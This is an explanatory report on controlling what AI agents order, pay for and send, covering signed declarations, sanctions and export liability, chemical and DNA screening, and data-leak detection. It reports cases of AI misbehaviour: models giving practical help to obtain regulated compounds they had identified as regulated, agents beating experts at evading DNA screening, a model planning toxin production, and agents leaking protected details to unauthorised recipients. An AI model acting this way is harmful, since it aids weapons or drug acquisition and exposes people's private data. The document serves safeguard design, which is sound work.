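The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the whole file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code. The sender's software then signs the declaration with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can tell if the declaration was altered later. Software publishers sign programs in the same way. In freight, American rules already let rail shippers certify hazardous goods with an electronic signature, as J. J. Keller's *§172.204 Shipper's certification* shows.

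A valid signature proves only that someone with the laboratory's key signed this description of this file, not that the description is true. SabreTech could have validly signed its shipping ticket, and the boxes would still have held live generators. An agent misled by a prompt injection still produces valid signatures, and so does a thief who has copied the key. The link between a declaration and what it describes is weaker still for physical goods. Nobody can calculate a fingerprint of two litres of solvent, so the declaration can only cite a batch or seal number, and somebody can refill the bottle with something else.

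Signatures are still worth having, because they let the receiver attribute errors. A supplier can't deny a declaration it signed, and a gateway can keep a record of each sender's mistakes. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 payloads, 100 of them with false declarations, and the gateway examines a random 2%. On average it will find two of the false ones. The other 98 get through, so sampling is a poor way to stop false declarations, but it gives the gateway an 87% chance of finding at least one and learning that the sender has a problem.

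The laboratory can also improve on freight practice by requiring a declaration for every payload, even harmless ones, so that a missing declaration would stop the transfer. But agents would then produce thousands of declarations that nothing is restricted, and an agent could attach one by default without looking at the file. The random examinations are therefore needed for these declarations too.

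### Three standards of knowledge

When a restricted payload gets through on a false declaration, liability may depend on what the sender knew. American sanctions law is the harshest of the three regimes here. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can impose civil penalties under strict liability, regardless of knowledge or intent. Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, apply this rule to AI agents in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*. They add that OFAC has broad discretion over whether to bring a case, and considers whether the company had controls in place, cooperated and reported the violation itself.

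Criminal penalties for sanctions violations require that the violation be wilful or knowing, but wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Enzer and colleagues give the example of a deployer who knows that its agent deals with poorly vetted counterparties but deliberately avoids screening them.

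Export control relies more on knowledge, especially in its rules on end use. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer if an exporter consciously disregarded or avoided the facts. BIS publishes a list of red flags, such as a buyer who won't explain what a product is for or whose business has no use for it. An exporter who sees a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. But exporting a listed item without the required licence can bring a civil penalty even if the exporter made an innocent mistake.

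Under hazardous-materials law, a carrier may rely on the shipper's information unless it knows that the information is wrong, or would know if it took reasonable care. PHMSA repeated this rule to a correspondent who complained that state inspectors were penalising carriers for placards that shippers had failed to provide. Whether a carrier should have known is open to dispute. FreightWaves' *DOT Reviews Knowledge Behind Hazmat Violations* reports that, after FedEx approached the transport department, the department called for more guidance and a public meeting on the question.

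Suppose the laboratory's agent is about to ship the pump to a new customer. The paperwork is in order, but according to an old email in the agent's inbox, the customer supplies a weapons programme. If the customer is under sanctions, the laboratory could be civilly liable even if nobody noticed the email. Under the export rules, the email is a red flag, and shipping anyway could be a knowing violation. Under a reasonable-person test, the outcome would depend on whether a careful shipper would have found and understood the email.

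It's unclear whether the laboratory "knows" something that its agent has processed but no employee has read. The law has long treated much of what a human agent learns as the employer's knowledge, but software doesn't fit easily into that doctrine. But the email is on the laboratory's own system, and the log may show that the agent opened it. When an agent reads everything, its deployer can less plausibly say it had no way of knowing a fact. This gives a badly run company a reason to keep poor logs, but doing so to avoid finding out moves it closer to wilful blindness.

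### A payment to a sanctioned wallet

Enzer and colleagues start from a real event. Tether, which issues a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks the value of a currency), worked with US law enforcement to freeze about $344 million in tokens in wallets linked to Iran's central bank. OFAC added two wallet addresses to its sanctions list. The lawyers then imagine that an American company's AI agent had made routine payments to those wallets.

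They expect enforcement to depend on who had control, knowledge and benefit, rather than on whether software can be an "agent" in the legal sense, which traditionally requires consent to act for someone else. Control includes funding the wallet, setting the agent's permissions, controlling the signing of transactions and being able to block the payment. Knowledge covers anyone who had, or could have had, access to warning signs such as screening results and wallet risk data. Benefit means economic gain from the transaction or from using the agent.

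Suppose a solvent supplier emails the laboratory's agent to ask for payment in stablecoin to a new wallet, which turns out to belong to a sanctioned company. A staff member had approved the address without screening it against the sanctions list. The laboratory does badly on all three factors, because it funded the agent's wallet, set the spending limit, received the solvent and could have checked the address. The lawyers expect the authorities to view a deployer like this as "first in line".

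The company that provides the wallet also risks liability if it signs transactions or fails to do screening that could have stopped the payment. The stablecoin's issuer could be liable if it has the power to freeze tokens. The lawyers don't discuss the company that made the model. Under their factors, it would usually be much less exposed to liability than the laboratory, since it neither funded the wallet nor chose the payee. That could change if it also ran the agent and held the signing key.

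They recommend that agents pause when suspicious facts arise, record their analysis and refer some cases to a person. They warn that the authorities may treat the lack of such a procedure as evidence of inadequate controls. They also suggest contracts that shift losses to other parties. An indemnity from the supplier might reimburse the laboratory for a penalty, but it wouldn't prevent OFAC from imposing one. A supplier that hides its ownership is also unlikely to pay.

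### Should deployers be strictly liable?

The best argument for strict liability is that it removes the deployer's incentive to stay ignorant. The deployer chooses the agent, its permissions and its checks. Outsiders can't easily find out what the deployer knew, and under strict liability they don't need to. The deployer also has to consider the harm that remains after every reasonable precaution, which it could otherwise ignore.

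An invented example shows how the liability rule can change which payments a deployer makes. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's payments is forbidden and each forbidden payment does €200,000 of harm, so the expected harm is €20 per payment. Screening costs €2 per payment and catches 90% of the forbidden ones, which reduces the expected harm to €2 and makes the full cost of a screened payment €4. If the law demands only reasonable care, the deployer screens and bears only the €2 screening cost, so it will make a payment worth €3 to it. Under strict liability, with damages equal to the harm, it bears the full €4 and won't make that payment.

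The result changes if the penalty is much greater than the harm. With a penalty of €2 million for each forbidden payment, the deployer would bear €22 per payment and give up many payments that do more good than harm. It might refuse all payments to some countries or to new suppliers. Legislators can justify penalties above the harm when the authorities catch few violations, but a company that reports its own violations is certain to be caught. OFAC therefore has good reason to give credit for self-disclosure, since strict liability without it would discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes.

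Strict liability for the deployer can also penalize the wrong party. If a supplier lied or a model developer shipped a serious defect, the laboratory may have had no practical way to prevent the violation. A penalty that would be minor for a bank could close a small laboratory. The laboratory can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, but only if that party is solvent and within reach of the courts. There may also be more than one party at fault, as with Flight 592, where the NTSB found causal failures at the contractor, the airline and the regulator.

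OFAC's approach seems a reasonable model for deployers whose agents move money or restricted goods. A violation doesn't require proof of knowledge, but the response depends on how careful the deployer was. This approach fits less well where the agent only carries something that another company has packed and declared. The hazardous-materials rule lets a courier's agent, which can't see into the box, rely on the declaration unless there are signs of trouble. That puts more of the burden on the shipper, who can see what is inside.

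PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that, at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026, lawmakers pressed Circle, a stablecoin issuer, on the identity controls needed when software initiates a transaction. Circle's Heath Tarbert told them that AI agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Enzer and colleagues note that the rules now being written under the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law, could increase issuers' sanctions duties. Identity controls would help investigators find the deployer behind a payment but, like a signature on a declaration, they would not stop an agent with a verified identity from paying a sanctioned supplier.

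## Recognising restricted chemicals and DNA in an order

When the laboratory's agent orders a reagent, the supplier needs to know what the agent wants to buy and who is behind the order, and may refuse the sale on either ground. Identifying the buyer is easier at the laboratory's own gateway, because it serves a known laboratory's agent. But the gateway can enforce its rule against listed substances only if it can detect them in an order.

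### What chemical sellers have to check

In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps a list of chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also go into illegal drugs. For many of them, a seller must get proof of the buyer's identity and keep a record when a sale exceeds a set quantity. The seller must also report suspicious orders to the DEA, such as those involving an extraordinary quantity or an unusual method of payment or delivery. Selling a listed chemical is a crime if the seller knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make drugs illegally.

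Sandia National Laboratories' *TESI Software User Manual* describes a program that helps small and medium-sized sellers make this kind of check for chemicals with both civilian and weapons uses. The program marks hazardous products and compares customers and banks with sanctions lists. It also shows the addresses and banks from a customer's earlier orders, so the seller can spot changes. The salesperson answers a few questions, including whether the order is larger than usual and whether the customer has a clear and legitimate purpose. The program counts the warning signs in each category and compares the totals with those for the customer's previous order. The seller decides how to respond and needs its own procedure for doing so, with options ranging from delaying the shipment to notifying the authorities.

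According to the manual, companies have stopped sales of precursor chemicals just because the buyer acted suspiciously. Suspicious behaviour will be harder to spot when the buyer is an AI agent, which can write a fluent explanation for any order and never looks nervous. The supplier has to rely more on things the agent can't produce by writing well, such as a verified account, a known delivery address and a history of similar orders. Order history also catches honest mistakes. If the laboratory usually buys two litres of acetone a month and its agent misreads a unit and orders 200, the size of the order should prompt a phone call.

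### One compound, many names

Acetone is also called propanone, 2-propanone and dimethyl ketone. Its number in the main chemical registry is 67-64-1, and every supplier has its own catalogue number for it. Chemists can also write its structure as text in a notation called SMILES, where "CC(=O)C" and "CC(C)=O" both mean acetone. A gateway that searches orders for the word "acetone" would miss most of these.

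The usual remedy is to convert every name and notation into one standard form of the structure and compare the structures. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChemGuard-MS*, did this when they built a screening system for AI models with access to chemical tools. They collected 3,819 records from sources such as drug databases, control agencies and Canadian legislation. After conversion, 468 records turned out to be duplicates and seven could not be processed, which left 3,344 different compounds. A purchasing gateway also has to handle orders for trade names and mixtures that don't correspond to any single structure, and it can hold these until someone identifies the contents.

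Once the gateway has a structure, it can look for an exact match on a control list. A match is easy to explain to the person whose order it stops, and it doesn't depend on a statistical model. But exact matching misses unlisted compounds, and makers of new recreational drugs keep producing close variants of banned ones.

Software can also search for chemicals that are structurally similar to restricted ones. It describes each molecule as a set of small features, such as an atom and its immediate neighbours, and divides the number of features two molecules share by the number of distinct features they have between them. If one molecule has 50 features, another has 45 and they share 40, the score is 40/55, or 73%. A high score is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the two compounds are equally dangerous, because a small change to a molecule can greatly alter its effects.

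Property prediction is meant to assess a compound more directly by what it does. The software can compare general physical properties, or use a model trained on laboratory measurements to estimate whether the compound acts on particular proteins in the body. This could in principle identify a dangerous drug whose structure is very different from those of known ones.

### Testing the methods on newly controlled drugs

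Shao and colleagues tested these methods on 132 past decisions by American authorities to control a compound. For each decision, the software could compare the compound only with those controlled earlier. This is a fairer test than randomly splitting today's list, which would let the software learn from related compounds that were controlled later. In 25 cases there were too few earlier compounds for a comparison, which left 107 cases.

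The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of ordinary background compounds would trigger it. Using similarity and physical properties, the software detected 90 of the 107 newly controlled compounds it could score. It detected 57 of the 58 whose core structure had already appeared among controlled drugs, and 33 of the 49 whose core structure was new. If the 25 compounds it couldn't score are counted as misses, it detected 68% of the total.

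Adding the predictions of biological activity, which might have caught dangerous compounds that a list would miss, did not help. The software then detected 89 of the 107 compounds, including 32 of the 49 with new structures. It found one that it had missed before, but missed two that it had found. The predictions also raised the scores of some harmless compounds, so the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold to keep false alarms at about 5%. Better activity models might improve the results.

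This suggests that deployers could usefully add similarity screening to a control list, since it would have flagged most of these drugs before they became illegal. But it would have missed about a third of those with new core structures, even though it would also have stopped one in twenty ordinary compounds.

### What models know and what they help with

A deployer might hope to skip these checks and rely on the language model, which was trained on a great deal of chemistry and may be able to identify regulated compounds. Shao and colleagues audited 22 models to see whether being able to identify a risky compound kept a model from helping someone get it. They used 100 risky compounds from their collection and 200 reference compounds that had been inactive in toxicity tests. In separate conversations, they asked each model to identify a compound and to help someone make, prepare or obtain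 it. People then labelled the answers.

When identifying the risky compounds, the models mentioned their regulatory status 64.9% of the time. In 73.2% of those cases (1,045 of 1,428), the same model gave substantial practical help with the compound in the other conversation, compared with 77.8% of cases where it had not mentioned the compound's status. The difference is under five percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 17 points less help to eight points more, so the audit provides no good evidence that models were more careful with compounds they had identified as regulated.

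The models gave the warnings and the help in separate conversations, so they were not ignoring a warning they had just written. The count also includes partial help, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of the answers would have worked in a laboratory. Still, a deployer can't assume that a model that identifies a substance as controlled will act accordingly. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned regulatory status about equally often (85% and 81%), but Kimi helped in 96% of cases and Gemini in 10%. Newer models have since appeared, and they could behave either way.

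Asking a more specific question brings out more of what a model knows. In a smaller test with eight models and four listed precursors, the models said the compound was a precursor in only 4 of 64 answers when asked generally to identify it, but in 44 of 64 when asked directly about its precursor status. However, only seven of the answers to direct questions cited a suitable legal framework. Some cited the wrong one, and others argued from the compound's being toxic or corrosive, which doesn't make it a listed precursor. All four compounds were precursors, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 64 out of 64, and the test doesn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms.

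### Judging the compound and the request together

Shao and colleagues' ChemGuard-MS sits outside the model and assesses the compound separately from what the user wants to do with it. It assesses the compound using the control lists, similarity and predictions described above. To assess the user's intent, a small language model fine-tuned for the task sorts requests into four types: describing a compound, protecting people from it, making or transforming it, and acquiring it.

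The system then combines the answers. It allows descriptions and protective advice even for a dangerous compound, so a worker can still ask how to store a toxic reagent or clean up a spill. It blocks requests to make or acquire a compound it has flagged. If the compound isn't flagged but the evidence is incomplete, or the classifier gives conflicting answers, the system holds the request for review. Otherwise the request goes ahead.

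The main benchmark used 410 reference compounds and 82 compounds that American authorities began controlling after 2016. The researchers combined each compound with 64 standard requests, half about making or acquiring it and half about describing it or protecting people.

| Request | Compounds | Blocked | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make or acquire | 82 controlled | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
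| Make or acquire | 410 reference | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| Describe or protect | All 492 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 98.3% |

The system did not automatically approve any request to make or acquire a controlled compound. It blocked 93.9% of the 2,624 requests and held the rest, but the outcome depended entirely on the compound. It blocked all 32 requests for each of 77 compounds and held all 32 for each of the other five. The result is therefore best treated as a test of 82 compounds, for which chance alone leaves a range of roughly 87% to 97%.

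The result also depends heavily on the control list. The researchers limited the molecular models to data from before 2016, but they gave the system a federal registry that helped flag 59 of the compounds. The molecular models alone flagged the other 18. So the benchmark measures how well the whole system enforces a current list, while the test on newly controlled drugs better indicates how it would handle substances that aren't yet controlled.

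The system blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or acquire ordinary compounds. The molecular models flagged 17 of the 410 reference compounds, and the system held another 86 because their identity or source records needed checking. A laboratory could probably clear many of these holds by verifying each compound once and storing the answer, as it could with export classifications, but they would still be a nuisance in the first few months.

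All 269 informational requests that the system wrongly restricted came from two templates, one for questions about approval forms for acquiring samples and one for requests to edit an existing text. Both contain words like those in a real order, although the user only wants help with paperwork. More training examples of office work might prevent these errors.

The benchmark has some important limits. Medicines and new recreational drugs make up 88.5% of the collection, so it provides less evidence about industrial poisons or chemical weapons precursors. The researchers had examined the wording of the requests during development, and real users will phrase their requests differently. The researchers also simulated the tool calls, and they propose testing with live laboratory tools as a next step.

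The value of judging requests also depends on where a deployer puts the system. In an assistant that answers chemists' questions and operates equipment, judging requests avoids having to choose between refusing to discuss a compound and helping with everything. But every order from the laboratory's purchasing agent is a request to acquire something, so a system checking those orders would have to rely almost entirely on its judgement of the compound. The system also doesn't consider who is asking, so a forensic laboratory licensed to buy samples of controlled drugs would need an exception.

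### How DNA suppliers screen a sequence

Some companies make DNA to order. The customer sends a sequence of letters standing for DNA's four building blocks, called nucleotides, and the company sends back the molecule. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes this step as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

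A DNA order is easier to check than a solvent order in one respect, because the sequence fully describes the product and the supplier doesn't have to trust a label or open a bottle. The hard part is working out what the sequence does.

Suppliers mostly recognise restricted items by comparison. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that software compares a DNA order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other "sequences of concern", and flags close matches for review. It compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research purpose is plausible, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a virus.

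### Proteins redesigned by AI

Similarity screening depends on a dangerous sequence resembling one already in the database, and AI tools for protein design make that less certain. A team led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that such tools could redesign harmful proteins to have quite different sequences but probably still fold into similar shapes. Most suppliers' screening software relied on sequence similarity and could have trouble detecting the redesigned proteins. The team also showed that updating the software improved detection.

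In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether four updated programs could still recognise the redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. They used 5,505 sequences, including some of the natural originals, and 1,036 harmless controls. They cut the DNA into pieces of eight lengths, from 200 nucleotides down to 25, and counted a sequence as detected if the program flagged any piece of it.

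Two of the programs did about as well on pieces of around 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences. A third missed more as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth did better. The researchers combined both kinds of error into a correlation score, where 1 means that every answer is right and 0 is no better than chance. At 50 nucleotides, the four programs, which a supplier might think of as interchangeable, scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sequences, a program that was right about 75% of each would score 0.5, and one that was right about 90% of each would score 0.8.

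The test shows that the better programs usually still flag a recognisable sequence after it is cut into pieces. Because the test included only sequences that at least three of the four programs had flagged when intact, it doesn't measure how many redesigned proteins the better programs would miss altogether.

Wittmann and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with harmless proteins in which the design tools did not seem good enough to produce proteins that still worked and were also different enough to escape updated screening software. But they expect similarity screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent tested on a benchmark called ABC-Bench did better than the median human expert at several digital tasks, including evading DNA screening. This was a computer exercise and doesn't show that the resulting molecules would do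 anything.

*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening sequences by their predicted function. The idea is that a protein must meet physical and chemical requirements to do a particular job, so a model could learn to recognise the job even in an unfamiliar sequence. The proposal starts with toxins, whose functions are simpler than the many that make a virus dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues agree that such methods are needed but say that none is ready for suppliers to use. They don't know whether any method could predict the function of a very short piece from its sequence alone. The supplier would probably also need to look at the customer and other orders.

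That makes suppliers rely more on checking customers, just as AI agents make those checks harder. If a laboratory's agent orders DNA for an outside client, the supplier may verify the laboratory without learning that the client exists. American guidance from 2023 recommended that customers also verify anyone to whom they pass on a sequence of concern, and that everyone involved keep records of the transfer, according to ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office.

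### Enzymes that make toxins

Databases of dangerous sequences can also miss DNA that hasn't been redesigned, such as genes for the enzymes that make some toxins. Some toxins are proteins, which DNA can encode directly. Others are small molecules that cells build in several steps, each with its own enzyme. DNA for one of these enzymes doesn't encode the toxin itself, so a supplier that checks only for viruses, dangerous bacteria and toxic proteins may not flag it.

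In *Building Barricades*, Roehner, Bartley and colleagues (2026) studied this risk at the American research company BBN. They connected a language model to existing biological design software and asked it to plan the production of several known toxins. The model produced designs that looked plausible, which the researchers have not published. They conclude that AI could let people with only introductory training do planning that now takes expertise. In their view, the strongest remaining barrier is that many known production routes are long and use complicated enzymes.

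The BBN team proposes that DNA suppliers screen for "chokepoint" enzymes, which are key enzymes in the known routes to regulated toxins. A supplier could then detect an attempt to make a toxin without recognising every gene involved. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, an industry-led group that helps standardise screening, has begun to introduce safeguards based on these enzymes. The team also wants chemical suppliers to check who buys the compounds that chokepoint enzymes act on and to look for unusual combinations of purchases, while notifying customers and protecting their privacy.

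This seems a sensible addition, because it puts the extra checks on a small number of sequences. Nobody has yet published figures on how many harmful orders it would catch or how many harmless ones it would stop. The enzymes come from known routes, and the BBN team warns that design software may find others. The proposal therefore extends the list of restricted sequences, but somebody must still keep that list up to date.

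### The law in December 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. In 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts this among the episodes that exposed the weakness of existing safeguards. An industry consortium agreed on common procedures, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

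In 2024 the government went further and made screening a condition of federal research funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the plan, which was to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides at first and lower the limit to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months to replace it.

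According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a U.S. policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government will phase in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

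The biggest change is that NIST will now verify the screening services. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the old system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will also set standards and send test orders or mount other mock attacks to see what gets through. Given how much the four programs in Wittmann's test varied, independent testing is probably more useful than further assurances from suppliers.

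The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This builds a payload control into the equipment, since the laboratory can still make DNA but the machine checks each sequence. Older machines are a problem because the policy covers only new ones and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the rest, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the reaction. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy but worries that the minimum length leaves room for split orders.

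The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, who do an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that serves only these buyers can avoid the cost of screening and undercut its competitors. Two bills in Congress would change this, but neither has passed. The table compares the new policy with the Senate bill and the European rules.

| Rule | Status | Who must screen | Consequence of a violation |
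|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | In force by stages until October 2027 | Suppliers to buyers with federal life sciences funding | Buyers can lose funding, for up to five years |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Introduced in January 2026, not passed | All suppliers to buyers in the United States | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
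| UK guidance | Published in October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None |

The U.S. Senate bill *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department maintain a list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for adding new ones. Auditors would check suppliers and send them test orders at random intervals. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get a quicker review, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. These concessions matter for an agent that places many routine orders, because the agent would be nearly useless if suppliers held each order for a full customer check.

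The industry has been unusually willing to accept regulation. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, and the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cites an open letter supporting mandatory screening from researchers and executives at AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mehta and Hopkins also favour legislation, though they warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. American buyers purchase 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep them as customers.

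Screening is currently limited outside a few countries. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify, though others may screen without saying so. China has no national screening rule, but Mehta and Hopkins note that large Chinese suppliers such as BGI take part in the industry consortium and say they follow its standards.

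The laboratory's agent could easily run into this patchwork if it searches the web for the cheapest supplier. If the laboratory receives federal funding, a single purchase from an uncertified company could count against the whole institution once the new rules apply. The health department will publish a list of certified suppliers, so the gateway can hold any DNA order to a company not on the list. The gateway doesn't need to analyse the sequence itself, because that is left to a supplier whose screening has been tested.

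## Recognising restricted data in an agent's messages and tool calls

When a gateway checks a reagent order, the payload is at least known to be a substance, but an email or the arguments of a tool call can contain almost anything.

Some restricted data is recognisable by its form. A payment card number has a standard length and a check digit, and many access keys begin with a known prefix. Other data is recognisable only by its content. "The biopsy shows lymphoma" is a diagnosis in ordinary words, and a drawing of a pump may be export-controlled because of the flow rate written on it. In other cases, only the context makes the data restricted. The laboratory's finance office may email a salary figure to the payroll clerk but not to a colleague at the next desk, even if the emails are otherwise identical.

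### Patterns and classifiers

Companies have long scanned outgoing mail for restricted data, a practice called data-loss prevention. The simplest scanners use pattern matching. A pattern for American social security numbers matches groups of three, two and four digits. A pattern for card numbers can also test the last digit, which a formula derives from the others. This test rejects about 90% of random digit strings. Pattern matching is fast, but harmless data can have the same form as restricted data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a ticket number, TIC-987-65-4321, that looks like a social security number.

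Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. One common type marks words that are probably names, places or organisations. A language model can also judge whether a sentence reveals a diagnosis, even if it doesn't name the disease. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 segments of agents' activity.

| Method | Leaks found | Harmless segments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for marker strings planted in the data | 8% | 0% |
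| Markers plus patterns and name recognition | 18% | 0.2% |
| Language model as judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All of these together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 4.8% for the language model alone, so the model's false-alarm rate is uncertain by about a percentage point. The patterns did badly because most of the leaks were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient was treated for diabetes instead of the diagnosis code. The patterns would do better on a collection with more card numbers. The language model's results depend on an adjustable threshold. In a smaller calibration test, the strictest setting missed 2.8% of leaks and flagged 12.4% of harmless segments, while the most lenient missed 21.3% and flagged 1.2%.

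Restricted data can also be implicit. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks for the weather near an oncologist's office at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The agent's call to the weather service contains no diagnosis, but the name of a cancer hospital suggests one. A pattern can catch this only if somebody has listed the hospital as a sensitive place.

### Contextual integrity

Neither patterns nor content classifiers can catch the misdirected salary email, because nothing in its text is wrong. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Judging a flow requires knowing not only the kind of information but also whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms it passes. A doctor may describe a patient's symptoms to a specialist in confidence,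 but sending the same description to the patient's employer violates the norm.

The gateway can read the recipient from the tool call, and a classifier can estimate the type of information. The other facts are harder to get. To enforce the rule that a client's results go only to that client's named contacts, the gateway needs the list of contacts and has to identify which client the results belong to. It could use a label on the file, if the label survived the agent's editing. Otherwise it has to infer the client from the text, which may be a table of numbers with no client name.

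### A ban defined by data type, headcount and destination

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR part 202, turns part of the context into facts that software can count or look up. It prohibits or restricts transactions that give "countries of concern", or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. University of Colorado Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

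The official text in the eCFR sets the thresholds for biological and biometric data. The other figures in the table come from Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) and *The DOJ Bulk Data Transfer Rule* by Lazzarotti, Silver and colleagues.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
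| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain combinations of personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The count covers the preceding 12 months and adds up all transactions between the same two parties. Suppose the laboratory's agent emails a Chinese partner genomic results for nine new American patients every month. Each email is far below the threshold, but the twelfth brings the total to 108. A gateway that checked each email separately would let all twelve through, so the gateway must keep a running count for each recipient.

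Occidental College notes that the rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data. This closes a loophole but makes it harder to count the people whose data is being sent. Without names, the gateway may not be able to tell whether two samples came from the same person, and it can't read an encrypted file. The laboratory would have to record the headcount before removing the names or encrypting the file. It can also be unclear whether the rule covers a destination. Lazzarotti and colleagues point out that the rule can reach vendors and contractors, so an agent might make a covered transfer just by sending a file to an online translation tool.

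The rule took effect on 8 April 2025. Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025) says the department did not prioritise civil enforcement against companies acting in good faith until after 8 July. The rule has applied in full since October 2025, according to Paul Hastings' *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*. In August 2026, the law firm White & Case described enforcement as active. Companies may carry out restricted transactions, unlike prohibited ones, if they meet federal security requirements and maintain a written compliance programme. They must also have an independent audit every year and keep records for at least ten years.

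This rule does not cover most improper flows. For example, it does not apply if the agent sends one client's diagnosis to another client in the same city, because the data concerns only one person and no country of concern is involved.

### How often agents leak

The largest recent test of such everyday leaks is AgentCIScope, a benchmark that Guo, Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. They tested 12 agents, built from eight models and four kinds of agent software, on 936 office tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an update on job candidates, "using the source wording", to send to an engineering manager. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included a note about an applicant's criminal record, which the manager was not authorised to see.

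A language model wrote the tasks and filled the applications with fictional data. To decide which details a recipient must not receive, the researchers had a model play three people with different attitudes to privacy, and kept a detail only if all three objected to sharing it. They also checked the flow of information against the text of a privacy law or policy. A human reviewer agreed with 94.3% of a sample of 157 protected details. One disagreement was over whether hotel staff should know a guest's personal preferences, which might improve the service. Some norms are unsettled, and a gateway will have to follow the deployer's decision on them.

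The table shows eight of the twelve agents.

| Model and agent software | Tasks with a leak in the first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
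| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

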